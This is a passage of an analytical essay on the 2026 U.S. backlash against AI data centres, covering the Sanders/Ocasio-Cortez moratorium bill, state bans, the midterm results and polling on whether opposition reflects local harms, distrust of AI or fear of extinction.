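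In October the group published an "America First AI Policy" that called for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Some safety advocates might welcome export controls as a way to slow foreign laboratories or gain leverage for a treaty. But the controls alone would leave American companies free to build superintelligence as fast as they could.

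## The federal data-centre moratorium bill and the 2026 elections

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the most left-wing members of Congress, proposed the national moratorium that Humans First rejected. They announced it on 25 March 2026, four days after the first Stop the AI Race march. Their bill would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment, so almost every group that opposes AI development had a reason to support it. A Republican Congress was never likely to pass it, but candidates for governor took up similar demands in their own states, and several of them won in November.

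### What the bill would ban

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban starting or continuing construction of AI data centres, and upgrading existing ones, from the day it became law. This is much stricter than many local bans, such as Howell Township's moratorium, which did not cover the application that had prompted it.

The bill applies to any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also applies to any data centre above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or that cools its hardware with liquid. Officials could apply this second test without knowing what software a building runs. Adjoining sites with the same owner count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by splitting a campus into small buildings.

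The bill also does not define "upgrading", but its definition of a data centre includes server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade. That could matter as much as the ban on construction, because new chips can greatly increase a building's computing power without making it larger.

The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said this would stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Probably no country has such laws, so the export ban would at first apply to allies as well as China.

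Sanders takes the fear of extinction more seriously than most politicians do. He has met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the bill's findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe people out. They also mention Demis Hassabis's remark that he would support a pause if everyone else paused, which Michaël Trazzi had counted as a success for his hunger strike. The findings have no legal force, but they show that the movement's arguments had reached the people who drafted the bill.

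### What would end the ban

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the ban.

The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before companies released them, to ensure that the products did not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres built afterwards could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive a subsidy. They would need the consent of affected communities and would have to create union jobs.

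Like the letter that Humans First organised in May, the safety condition covers a model's release but not its training. The bill's reporting rules would not close that gap. The energy secretary would have to publish quarterly figures on each data centre's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and wages. The rules do not cover how many chips a data centre holds or what it uses them for, which an inspector would need to know to find a dangerous training run.

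The bill is meant to give companies that badly want new data centres a reason to press Congress for safeguards instead of lobbying against them. Understanding AI pointed out that residents would get an immediate reprieve from construction, while advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labour rights would gain bargaining power over the laws that followed.

| Group | What it would get | What it would lack |
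|---|---|---|
| AI safety movement | Federal approval before release, an export ban | Limits on training in existing data centres |
| Unions | Laws against displacement, union jobs in later projects | Construction work while the ban lasted |
| Residents | An immediate halt, then a right to refuse | Any relief from data centres already running |
| Environmental groups | A rule against harm to the climate | Cuts in existing emissions |
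| Tenant groups | A possible share of AI companies' wealth | Anything on rents or evictions |

The groups would have to stay together after the ban began, though, because a later Congress could repeal it without meeting any of the conditions. More likely, Congress would meet only the easy ones. A law on electricity rates and union labour might satisfy many residents and most of the building trades, and the safety movement could be left defending the moratorium almost alone.

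One such difference had appeared by 24 June, when Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version with nine Democratic co-sponsors. The Senate bill's summary had listed "the future of humanity" among the things AI products must not threaten. The equivalent line in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) refers to "long-term economic and social stability". Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", though that phrase need not mean extinction.

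Few people expected either version to become law. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, and one professional forecaster told Understanding AI that its chances were "less than zero". Josh Hawley did not endorse the bill but said its sponsors were getting at a real concern.

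### How long a state ban would delay AI

Many safety advocates would support a moratorium if it gave researchers more time to make AI safe. Andy Masley, a writer who fears advanced AI but is best known for correcting exaggerated claims about data centres, doubts that state bans would give them much time. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. They would build some, so the real delay should be shorter.

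A rough calculation shows how little a state's one-year ban could slow the growth of American AI computing power. It assumes that the state would have received 2% of the country's new AI computing power that year, the average share for 50 states. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the American stock grows at that rate, two-thirds of the computing power in place at the end of a year is new, and losing 2% of the new part leaves the total about 1.3% smaller. Companies would normally add that much in four and a half days.

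Four and a half days is 108 hours, so getting to 5 to 10 hours also requires assuming that only about a twentieth to a tenth of the lost computing power would have gone into making better models. That is plausible for an ordinary state. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is used outside the leading laboratories, and the laboratories use a good deal of theirs to serve customers. But a ban in Texas could have several times the effect, as could a ban that stopped one of the sites where companies train their best models.

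Masley thinks there are only about a dozen such training sites, and he knew of no local campaign that had blocked one. They mainly need power and empty land, so companies can often put them far from anyone who would object, though Colossus in Memphis is an exception.

### Computers that train models and computers that run them

Companies train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over weeks or months, usually with a very large number of chips working together. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and chips in many separate buildings can do it. Existential risk comes mainly from training more capable systems, but a nearby data centre has the same effect on a household's electricity bill whether it is used for training or inference.

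Commentators disagree about how a shortage of data centres would affect training and inference. Masley expects it to limit mostly inference, making AI slower and more expensive for the public while training continues. He thinks this would be bad for safety, because people would see less of what AI can do just as it became more dangerous. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue that companies would instead cut training, because inference brings in the money, and that each would feel less pressure to race if its rivals could not expand either. They note that spending on Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model, had levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools, which they take as a sign that customers already have models good enough for most purposes.

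Masley's prediction seems more likely for the leading companies, at least at first. A company that expects a better model to win the market has more reason to protect its training when chips are scarce, because its rivals will find it harder to catch up. The leading companies can also outbid smaller users for existing chips. MacCarthy and Klaus could be right if investors wanted profits sooner.

A ban on data centres cannot separate training AI from running it, because today's AI chips can do both. David Krueger, the Montreal professor who helped organise the March protest in San Francisco, therefore wants governments to regulate the chips. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, proposes a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI and switch to chips that can only run approved models. People could go on using AI, and a stolen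 or smuggled chip would be useless for building a stronger system. The plan also depends on controlling the chips already in use. Krueger and his co-authors think governments could find more than 99.9% of them, but nobody has tried.

### A national ban with export controls

A national ban would stop developers from avoiding local bans by moving elsewhere in the country. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that crossed the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. It also argues that one town's data centre can raise bills across a utility region, so the neighbours need protection even if the town wants the project.

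Companies could still build data centres abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and found that speed mattered more to developers than energy prices or tax breaks. Under an indefinite American ban, companies could build sooner in almost any other country. OpenAI had already announced a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The bill's effect on AI progress therefore depends on the export controls. Without them, the ban could move future training sites to places where American regulators have less power.

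If the export controls worked, a national ban would cause a delay much more than fifty times as long as a ban in one state. When one state bans construction, a company can train its next model elsewhere, but under a national ban with export controls it would have almost nowhere to put a larger cluster of chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the bill would stop that growth in the United States.

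Sanders's bill would work sooner than a ban on new projects alone, because it would also halt construction already under way. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one two to three, so a law that stopped only new projects would let companies keep opening data centres for some time. Brookings makes this criticism of existing moratoria, which it says will not slow projects already under way.

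The bill would slow AI development without stopping it. Companies could train new models on the chips they already have, and researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Because the ban would prevent growth but leave existing computing power alone, it would achieve more if it started early. Chinese companies could also keep building with chips they already owned or made themselves. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so it could probably pause construction for a while without falling behind, though nobody can say for how long.

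Masley concedes that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy, but he objects that the backlash may never produce one. Voters have limited attention for AI, and if a candidate who bans data centres looks tougher than one who regulates AI models, politicians may choose the ban and leave the most dangerous work unregulated. Supporters of a ban can reply that the first restriction on an industry makes the next one easier. Sanders's record supports them, since six months after the data-centre bill he and Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. But Sanders was already worried about extinction, and a governor who adopts a moratorium because of electricity bills may see no need to go further.

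### The left's argument over moratoria

People on the left disagreed about the bill for other reasons. Within a few weeks of its introduction, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* called a moratorium "a massive strategic blunder for the Left". It objected that the campaigns borrowed the methods of residents who block whatever is proposed near their homes, and that a ban would probably concentrate wealth further. If nobody can build new data centres, the existing ones could become more valuable, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of them. The article argued for democratic control over how AI develops, and said a moratorium would not bring this about.

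Jacobin also published the case for a moratorium. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* also treats democratic control as the goal, but calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to win it. It describes the farmers of Howell Township, homeowners in Missouri and teenagers in Georgia as the kind of working-class coalition the left has long wanted. That description is generous, since some local opponents are well-off homeowners and many have no interest in who controls AI once a developer leaves.

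In his newsletter, Brian Merchant responded to the first article. He found almost all of its points unconvincing and thought it seriously misunderstood the class politics of data-centre fights. But he thought it raised the useful question of whether these movements were a dead end or a starting point for a wider politics of resisting and governing AI.

In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders accept that residents have legitimate complaints, but they fear that the fight over data centres draws attention away from the industry's political and financial influence. Masley fears that it draws attention away from catastrophic risk. Data centres are useful to organisers because they are easy to see and to vote on, but stopping one doesn't give the public any say over the model a company would have trained there.

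Both sides in the *Jacobin* debate wanted public control over AI but disagreed about whether a ban would help achieve it. The bill offers some support to each side. Its conditions would make companies negotiate with the public, the result hoped for in the second article. But Congress would decide whether the conditions had been met, and readers of the first article might reasonably doubt that this Congress would demand much from the companies.

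### Safety money and the Sanders camp in the primaries

In the 2026 Democratic primaries, people worried about AI sometimes funded campaigns against each other's candidates. In North Carolina's fourth district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam's challenge to Representative Valerie Foushee. A political fund led by Brad Carson, a prominent AI safety advocate, supported Foushee, who won narrowly in March.

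A similar divide appeared in San Francisco, where Scott Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Hollywood actors supported. One of his opponents, Saikat Chakrabarti, had been Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff.

The safety movement's strategy of working with lawmakers helps explain these choices. A fund that wants rules for the most powerful models will look for someone who can write a bill and get colleagues to vote for it, and an incumbent is often a safe choice. Sanders's supporters are more likely to ask who takes money from billionaires, and they may distrust any candidate helped by a fund connected with the technology industry, whatever the fund's purpose. Money from safety advocates was on the winning side of Foushee's close race, but the result doesn't show that the money decided it or that voters had AI in mind.

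The industry also spent money on the primaries. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced models that does not restrict where companies may build data centres. The choice of Bores supports one part of Masley's argument, that rules for models worry AI companies more than local bans do.

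The industry became more worried about data centres as the year went on. Build American AI, a group tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million when it announced a campaign to promote data centres, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, the group cited Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states. It particularly liked the approach of Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who was making data centres pay for their own infrastructure.

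### The midterms

Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative, beat Governor Greg Abbott of Texas on 3 November with 56% of the vote. Abbott had led by six or seven points in the summer and had begun the year with $105 million to her $3 million or $4 million. Radcliffe (2026), in *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, notes that no Democrat had won the governorship since 1990.

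Hinojosa had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on data centres, but votes for her did not simply show support for a ban. Abbott had already paused new grid approvals during a state audit, so both candidates were promising to restrain the industry. Hinojosa also argued that ordinary Texans had not shared in the state's economic success, and a political scientist told Radcliffe that Abbott's main problem was being a visible Republican in a bad year for the party. Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, also reports that she wanted the moratorium to last only until the legislature met in January, when a new Texas governor takes office.

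Georgia, another of Build American AI's model states, elected Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had called for a pause in data-centre construction. Hannah Pingree, who had also called for a pause, won in Maine, where Janet Mills had vetoed a moratorium in April. Two days after the election, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reported that Kansas and Alaska, which were still counting votes, looked likely to elect governors who wanted moratoria too. All three new governors-elect are Democrats, which will trouble anyone who wants the cause to stay bipartisan. But Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, a vulnerable Republican, won re-election after adopting the demand for a moratorium.

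Candidates for other offices campaigned on data centres in different ways. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, the new Democratic senator, James Talarico, wanted to end data centres' sales-tax exemption, which was projected to cost about $3.3 billion. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, presented data centres as a cost-of-living issue and supported a local moratorium near Ypsilanti. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the state's utility regulator for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which electricity bills were a major issue.

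Ruddock herself cautions that a single issue rarely decides a state or national race. Voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration enforcement, and Democrats won in many places that year.

Local ballot measures are better evidence, because people were voting directly on data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 40 of the 41 measures went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of them. Granville, Piqua and several other Ohio towns banned data centres outright, while Sunbury and others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of these measures got more than 70% of the vote. Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the places were not a random sample. The results still show that opponents could win public votes as well as fill planning meetings.

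AI companies' political funds gained little from their spending. Ruddock describes Leading the Future and its affiliates spending millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona, with Build American AI making an especially large effort in Ohio, where Brown won and the bans passed. The money may have helped some candidates in races where voters weren't thinking about AI, but it did not protect the industry where they were.

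Krueger concludes from the elections that voters want a pause on AI development itself. The ballot measures cannot support this conclusion, because a Granville resident who feared superintelligence and one who feared for her well could both vote for a ban. Krueger also has a reason to favour this reading, since he founded Evitable, a charity that warns the public about AI. His better evidence comes from opinion polls and from politicians whose demands go beyond data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said after the election that the party's first priority should include "a pause on advanced AI development" and a ban on superintelligence.

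The new governors could still affect construction. MacCarthy and Klaus cite one estimate that 41% of planned data-centre capacity is in states that back a pause, and another that half of proposed AI capacity is vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory for a fall in share prices that wiped out about $3 trillion, but MacCarthy and Klaus think investors were more worried about overspending. AI shares had been falling for weeks before the vote, and the research firm Gartner had estimated in October that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it.

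Even if all of those states acted, the effect on dangerous AI would probably be small. Their 41% is about twenty times an average state's share. If Narayanan's figure of 5 to 10 hours describes an average state and the delay grows in proportion, a year-long ban in all of them would set AI progress back by four to nine days, or less if developers moved some of the projects to other states.

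## What opinion surveys show about the backlash and AI risk

The ballot measures of November 2026 showed that many voters would reject a data centre, but not why. Surveys can also record people's reasons. They consistently show that opposition to data centres grew very quickly in the year before the election. Opinions about AI in general changed much less, and there is little sign that fear of extinction drove the growth in opposition.

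### Opposition from August 2025 to August 2026

The best-known series of polls comes from Heatmap Pro, the research arm of the news site Heatmap. Its pollster tells people that data centres house the servers behind the internet, apps and AI. It then asks, "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?", as Heatmap reported in February 2026. All four polls used the same wording, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

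| Fieldwork | Registered voters | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A national sample | 43% | 42% | +1 |
| February 2026 | 2,091 | 28% | 52% | −24 |
| 15–28 May 2026 | About 4,100 | 21% | 71% | −50 |
| 8–13 August 2026 | 2,045 | About 15% | 75% | About −60 |

Published figures for the first two polls differ by a point, probably because of rounding. The dates and sample size for the May poll come from *Record opposition* (2026), published by the technology site hi-tech.ua. The August support figure is inferred from the net figure of −60 that Masley quotes.

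Opposition to data centres had risen 29 points by May and 33 by August, but two figures published by Heatmap could suggest that the backlash shrank over the summer because they measure different things. In May, Heatmap said the public had swung 49 points against data centres, a figure repeated in Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. That was the fall in net support, which is the share in favour minus the share against. In August, Heatmap's founding executive editor, Robinson Meyer, wrote that Americans had moved 33 points, which was the rise in opposition alone. If 10 people in every 100 switch from support to opposition, opposition rises by 10 points but net support falls by 20.

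Most of the change came in the spring. Opposition grew by 19 points between February and May, but by only 4 in the next three months. The share who would strongly support a local data centre fell from 13% to 4% over the year.

Other pollsters found the same direction but very different levels. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose 12 points in about four months. The consultancy Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May and found slightly more support than opposition, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. A June poll by The Economist and YouGov, covered in Draeger's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026), was closer to Heatmap's results. The polling firm Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation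 (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centres, surveyed 2,007 adults for ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026).

| Fieldwork in 2026 | Where the data centre would be | Support | Oppose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | In the respondent's area | 21% | 49% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| 10–20 May | Near home | 38% | 34% | Axios |
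| June | In the community | 24% | 60% | Draeger |
| 16 June–19 July | In the respondent's area | 14% | 61% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| 8–12 August | In the community | 26% | 46% | ITIF |

Milltown found 34% opposed in the same month that Heatmap found 71%, a gap too large to be explained by people changing their minds. Part of the gap may come from how the pollsters reached people. Heatmap's pollster sends text messages, and people who answer an unexpected text about data centres may care more about them than members of an online panel, which Milltown used. The answer options also matter. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a local data centre, and a survey without that option would push some of them to one side. Milltown also advises leading AI laboratories, though that alone doesn't mean its numbers are wrong. Changes between repeats of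 the same survey are more trustworthy than the level of opposition found in any single survey.

Opposition also became more partisan as it grew. In Public First's polling for Politico, opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 33% to 53% among Kamala Harris voters between January and July, and from 26% to 33% among Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). The gap between the two groups grew from 7 points to 20. Most Republicans in Annenberg's survey still opposed a local data centre, so opposition remained bipartisan, but a campaign like Humans First had more reason to worry about a partisan split in July than in January.

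### Local harms or distrust of AI

Masley thinks people oppose data centres because of what they believe the centres do to a neighbourhood. He would find it more satisfying if the public shared his fear of advanced AI, but he admits that his explanation is convenient for him, since he spends his time correcting beliefs about data centres' local effects.

Masley's main evidence is opponents' answers to an open question, which Gallup put to its panel in April 2026 for *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Gallup put 14% in a category for negative views of AI and 13% in another for specific concerns about it. Some people may be in both, so Masley estimates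 that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI.

Udinmwen (2026) similarly reports, in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.*, that 90% of comments at hundreds of local government meetings were negative, with water and power among the main complaints. People who attend such meetings are not a random sample of the public.

Masley also doubts that the backlash is aimed at the technology companies. In the polling he cites, only 5% of Americans strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. The figure for Meta was higher, at 22%, but more people liked Facebook than disliked it. People who wanted to hurt Amazon could oppose its warehouses, but warehouses are among the more popular things to build. He blames the backlash on years of news stories about water and electricity, some of them wrong, which most people had no reason to check.

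The opposing view is that people cite water and bills because they already distrust AI, technology companies and big money. A data centre combines all three in one large building that offers few jobs and that a town council can refuse. On this view, correcting the facts changes few minds, because residents don't believe whoever is correcting them. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) quotes Miquel Vila, lead analyst at Data Center Watch, as saying of opponents with no data centre nearby, "What they oppose is AI."

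The two sides disagree partly about how far to trust people's own explanations. Some residents of Howell Township may have talked about wells when they feared AI. But if a commentator treats every stated reason as a cover for another, no answer can count against the commentator's theory. Masley notices that the hidden motive is usually whatever the commentator already cared about.

### Testing the two explanations

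A Public First survey suggests that support for data centres depends partly on what they are used for. The firm asked whether America should build more of several things. For data centres used for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favour and 24% against. For those used to train AI models, 31% were in favour and 33% against. Seb Wride, the firm's head of research, concluded that developers were facing "growing concern about AI in general".

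Location seems to matter as well. The same respondents opposed a new data centre in their own community by 20 points, even though the question gave no purpose for it. They were far less hostile to AI-training data centres somewhere in the country. The two questions differ in other ways, but the gap is hard to explain by dislike of AI alone.

Researchers at the University of Virginia favoured distrust as the explanation for the backlash. They randomly assigned 809 adults to consider a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power station or a landfill within 10 miles of home. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that respondents liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear power station, the data centre and the landfill. Each group had only about 200 people, but a separate Gallup survey in March also found more opposition to a local AI data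 centre (71%) than to a local nuclear power station (53%).

The Virginia respondents expected data centres to do less for their town than any of the other facilities, though they thought data centres would benefit the country almost as much as nuclear power would. A third of those asked about a warehouse brought up jobs unprompted, always favourably. Only 15% of those asked about a data centre brought up jobs, and a fifth of that group were sceptical. Respondents also rated data-centre developers as the most willing to break promises or hurt a community to get ahead.

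UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes from this that people are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Maura Austin, one of the researchers, similarly says in Kutner's *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (2026) that people were "channeling that resistance into data centers". The experiment doesn't establish this, because it never compared an AI data centre with an ordinary one and so could not isolate the effect of AI. Its clearest finding is that people object to a building that brings their town little benefit, which is a complaint about data centres themselves. Even the distrust of developers may follow from that, since Cole writes that people see them as opportunistic because they bring so little.

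An earlier survey by the same institute, the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), supports both sides. In June, it found that 65% of about 3,200 adults opposed a local data centre for AI. When asked why in an open question, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". When shown a list of five influences, including AI development, close to 80% of opponents said that all five had affected their judgment. A list reminds people of influences they might not think to mention in an open question. Many opponents seem to accept AI as a reason for their opposition, but comparatively few raise it unprompted.

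The institute also asked people who did not support a data centre how large a one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% said it would take more than $1 million. Answers to hypothetical questions about money are unreliable, but these suggest that many people see a local burden for which a company could compensate them. They would probably want more than $10,000 if they expected the data centre to help cause human extinction.

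Bove reports that in Milltown's survey, 59% of voters were worried that the gains from AI would go mainly to companies, while 67% were worried about rising energy bills and about half about the local environment. The concern about who gains is an objection to the AI industry, but it has nothing to do with whether AI might escape human control.

Axios reports that 49% of voters in Milltown's poll favoured a national moratorium and 34% opposed a data centre near home, so at least 15% must have backed the moratorium without opposing a data centre nearby. That is the reverse of the usual "not in my backyard" attitude, which was uncommon in a poll commissioned by the campaign group Climate Power. In *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), 52% opposed building data centres near where anyone lives, and only another 8% objected just to having one in their own community.

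News reports overinterpreted another Milltown figure. Bove's headline says that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, but Axios describes the 8% as opponents who say they know of one near their home. The Pew Research Center found that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, so many people probably have one nearby without knowing it. The Milltown figure still suggests that most opponents aren't reacting to noise from a nearby data centre. Pew also found that living near one made little difference to people's opinions.

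Annenberg's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that the backlash is mainly about AI. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. Yet the two groups opposed data centres at similar rates, 64% and 60% respectively. If that opposition came mostly from dislike of AI, frequent users should have been much less opposed. Distrust of AI could still contribute, because frequent users also worried about privacy and jobs.

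Distrust of AI may explain part of the opposition to data centres without explaining why it rose. Alternatively, people may have disliked AI all along and only gradually connected data centres with it. In December 2025, Clark and Halsey (2026), of the California Institute of Technology, found that more than 60% of voters already opposed a local "AI data center". Gallup used similar wording in March and found 71% opposed. Heatmap and Annenberg, which left "AI" out of the name, found only about half opposed in February and March, but their figures had reached or passed 60% by summer. By then, voters may have understood "data center" as they had understood "AI data center" six months earlier, but the pollsters offered different answer options, so the comparison is only suggestive.

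The evidence supports Masley's account of what most opponents consciously object to. It also supports one of his critics' claims, that the same building would be less unpopular if it had nothing to do with AI. Neither side has shown that many opponents are thinking about extinction.

### Where extinction ranks among other worries

When YouGov asked Americans in April 2023, 46% said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In mid-2025, 43% said so. These figures suggest that the fear was already common before the data-centre backlash began, and was not growing much.

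Annenberg asked people about AI's likely effects in 13 areas. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, followed by children's safety online and then jobs. For privacy, 69% expected harm and 6% expected good. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm. Extinction was not on the list, so the survey doesn't show where it would rank, but any group trying to recruit the public would find more people ready to talk about their data, their children and their work than about extinction.

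Campaigners' polls make the public seem much closer to the safety movement. *New Poll* (2026), commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, found that 69% of 1,004 likely voters agreed with the ban on superintelligence in the institute's own Pro-Human AI Declaration, while 9% disagreed. Few people would object to a ban that lasts until a technology is safe, and respondents did not have to weigh this one against any drawback, such as slower medical research.

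A more slanted question in that poll offered two visions of AI's future. The first combined human control, protection for children, privacy and relationships, and holding companies to account. The second was about moving fast and avoiding heavy rules. 80% of people chose the first and 10% chose the second. Someone who cared only about children's use of chatbots would have chosen the first, so the 80% doesn't show how many people fear losing control of AI.

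Many people would agree with a campaign against superintelligence if asked, but few would raise the subject themselves. When Gallup asked opponents of data centres an open question, at most 27% mentioned AI, and only some of those can have feared extinction. Such agreement may be enough to win a referendum on a ban, but it is a weak basis for a movement that needs people to turn up at meetings.

Survey questions asked more than once show that views of AI changed little during the backlash. In Annenberg's spring survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. By the summer it was 39%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In both seasons, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points. The questions about AI's effect and its regulation don't mention catastrophe, but a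 surge of alarm about extinction would probably have changed the answers to at least one of them.

Pew's longest-running question on AI asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about its growing use. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then levelled off, at 50% in June 2025. Masley dates the levelling-off to about the release of ChatGPT, which is slightly too early. The largest rise in public unease about AI came well before anyone organised a national protest against data centres.

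Views of data centres may have moved faster because fewer people already had one, and it is easier to form a first opinion than to change a view of AI that has been settled for three years. A December 2025 poll found that most Americans knew little about data centres (Aton, 2025, *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds*). In a January survey of 8,512 adults reported by TechSpot, nearly 40% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment and for home energy costs, but many were unsure.

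### Whether one worry displaces another

People who care about AI's present harms have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

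Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described immediate harms such as discrimination, or described AI's benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

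This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among issues. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a legislature has limited time even if voters' concern is unlimited. A senator who spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for work on discrimination. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of campaigning.

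Some safety advocates fear that a broad coalition's talk of jobs and water will crowd out concern about catastrophe, while PauseAI UK hopes that worry about job automation will lead people to it. Hoes and Gilardi's main result, which concerns the opposite effect, makes crowding out seem a little less likely but can't settle the matter. Immediate harms were already the larger concern, and that concern may be hard to displace. People seldom mention extinction unprompted, so a louder argument about bills might displace fear of it more easily.

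The available tests of messages about water don't measure how people feel about advanced AI. One survey measured support for a data centre after telling voters that it would reuse the same water for ten years. Masley first reported that support had jumped by 31 points, but withdrew the claim when a reader pointed out that 31% was the share of people who had become more supportive. Some of them may have moved only from strong opposition to mild opposition.

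The University of Virginia team has run a randomised experiment on which local investments by developers the public would prefer, questioning people before and after. The same method could test the coalition's assumption that concern about job loss can lead to concern about catastrophe. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about water, about job loss, about how job loss might lead to a loss of human control, or about something unrelated to AI, then ask everyone about extinction and a pause, and ask again a month later. If the assumption is right, people who read about job loss leading to a loss of control should end up more worried about catastrophe than those who read only about job loss.

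Without such an experiment, Annenberg's unchanged figures are the best available evidence. Opposition to data centres grew sharply over four months, while concern about AI showed no clear change. But the summer survey had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the spring survey was about the same size, a change of less than about five points, equivalent to just over 12 million American adults, could have gone undetected.

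### Why the trends cannot give the coalition credit

Opposition rose over the same period as the marches, letters and bills, but the order of events makes it hard to credit them with the rise. Heatmap found that opposition had already grown by 10 points by February 2026, before the London march, the Pro-Human AI Declaration or Senator Sanders's moratorium bill. It rose fastest between February and May, when the bill and the first Humans First meetings appeared, but much else happened in those months too. Opposition grew by only 4 points in the period that included July's 142 protests, though the protests might still have helped, since fewer people were left to persuade by then.

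Electricity prices are an obvious alternative explanation for opposition to data centres. The share of Americans who thought data centres had helped push up power prices rose from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in May 2026, according to *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026). Blaming data centres for higher bills may have led people to oppose them, or people who already disliked data centres may have been readier to blame them. Either could have happened without any help from a coalition, because people see their electricity bills every month.

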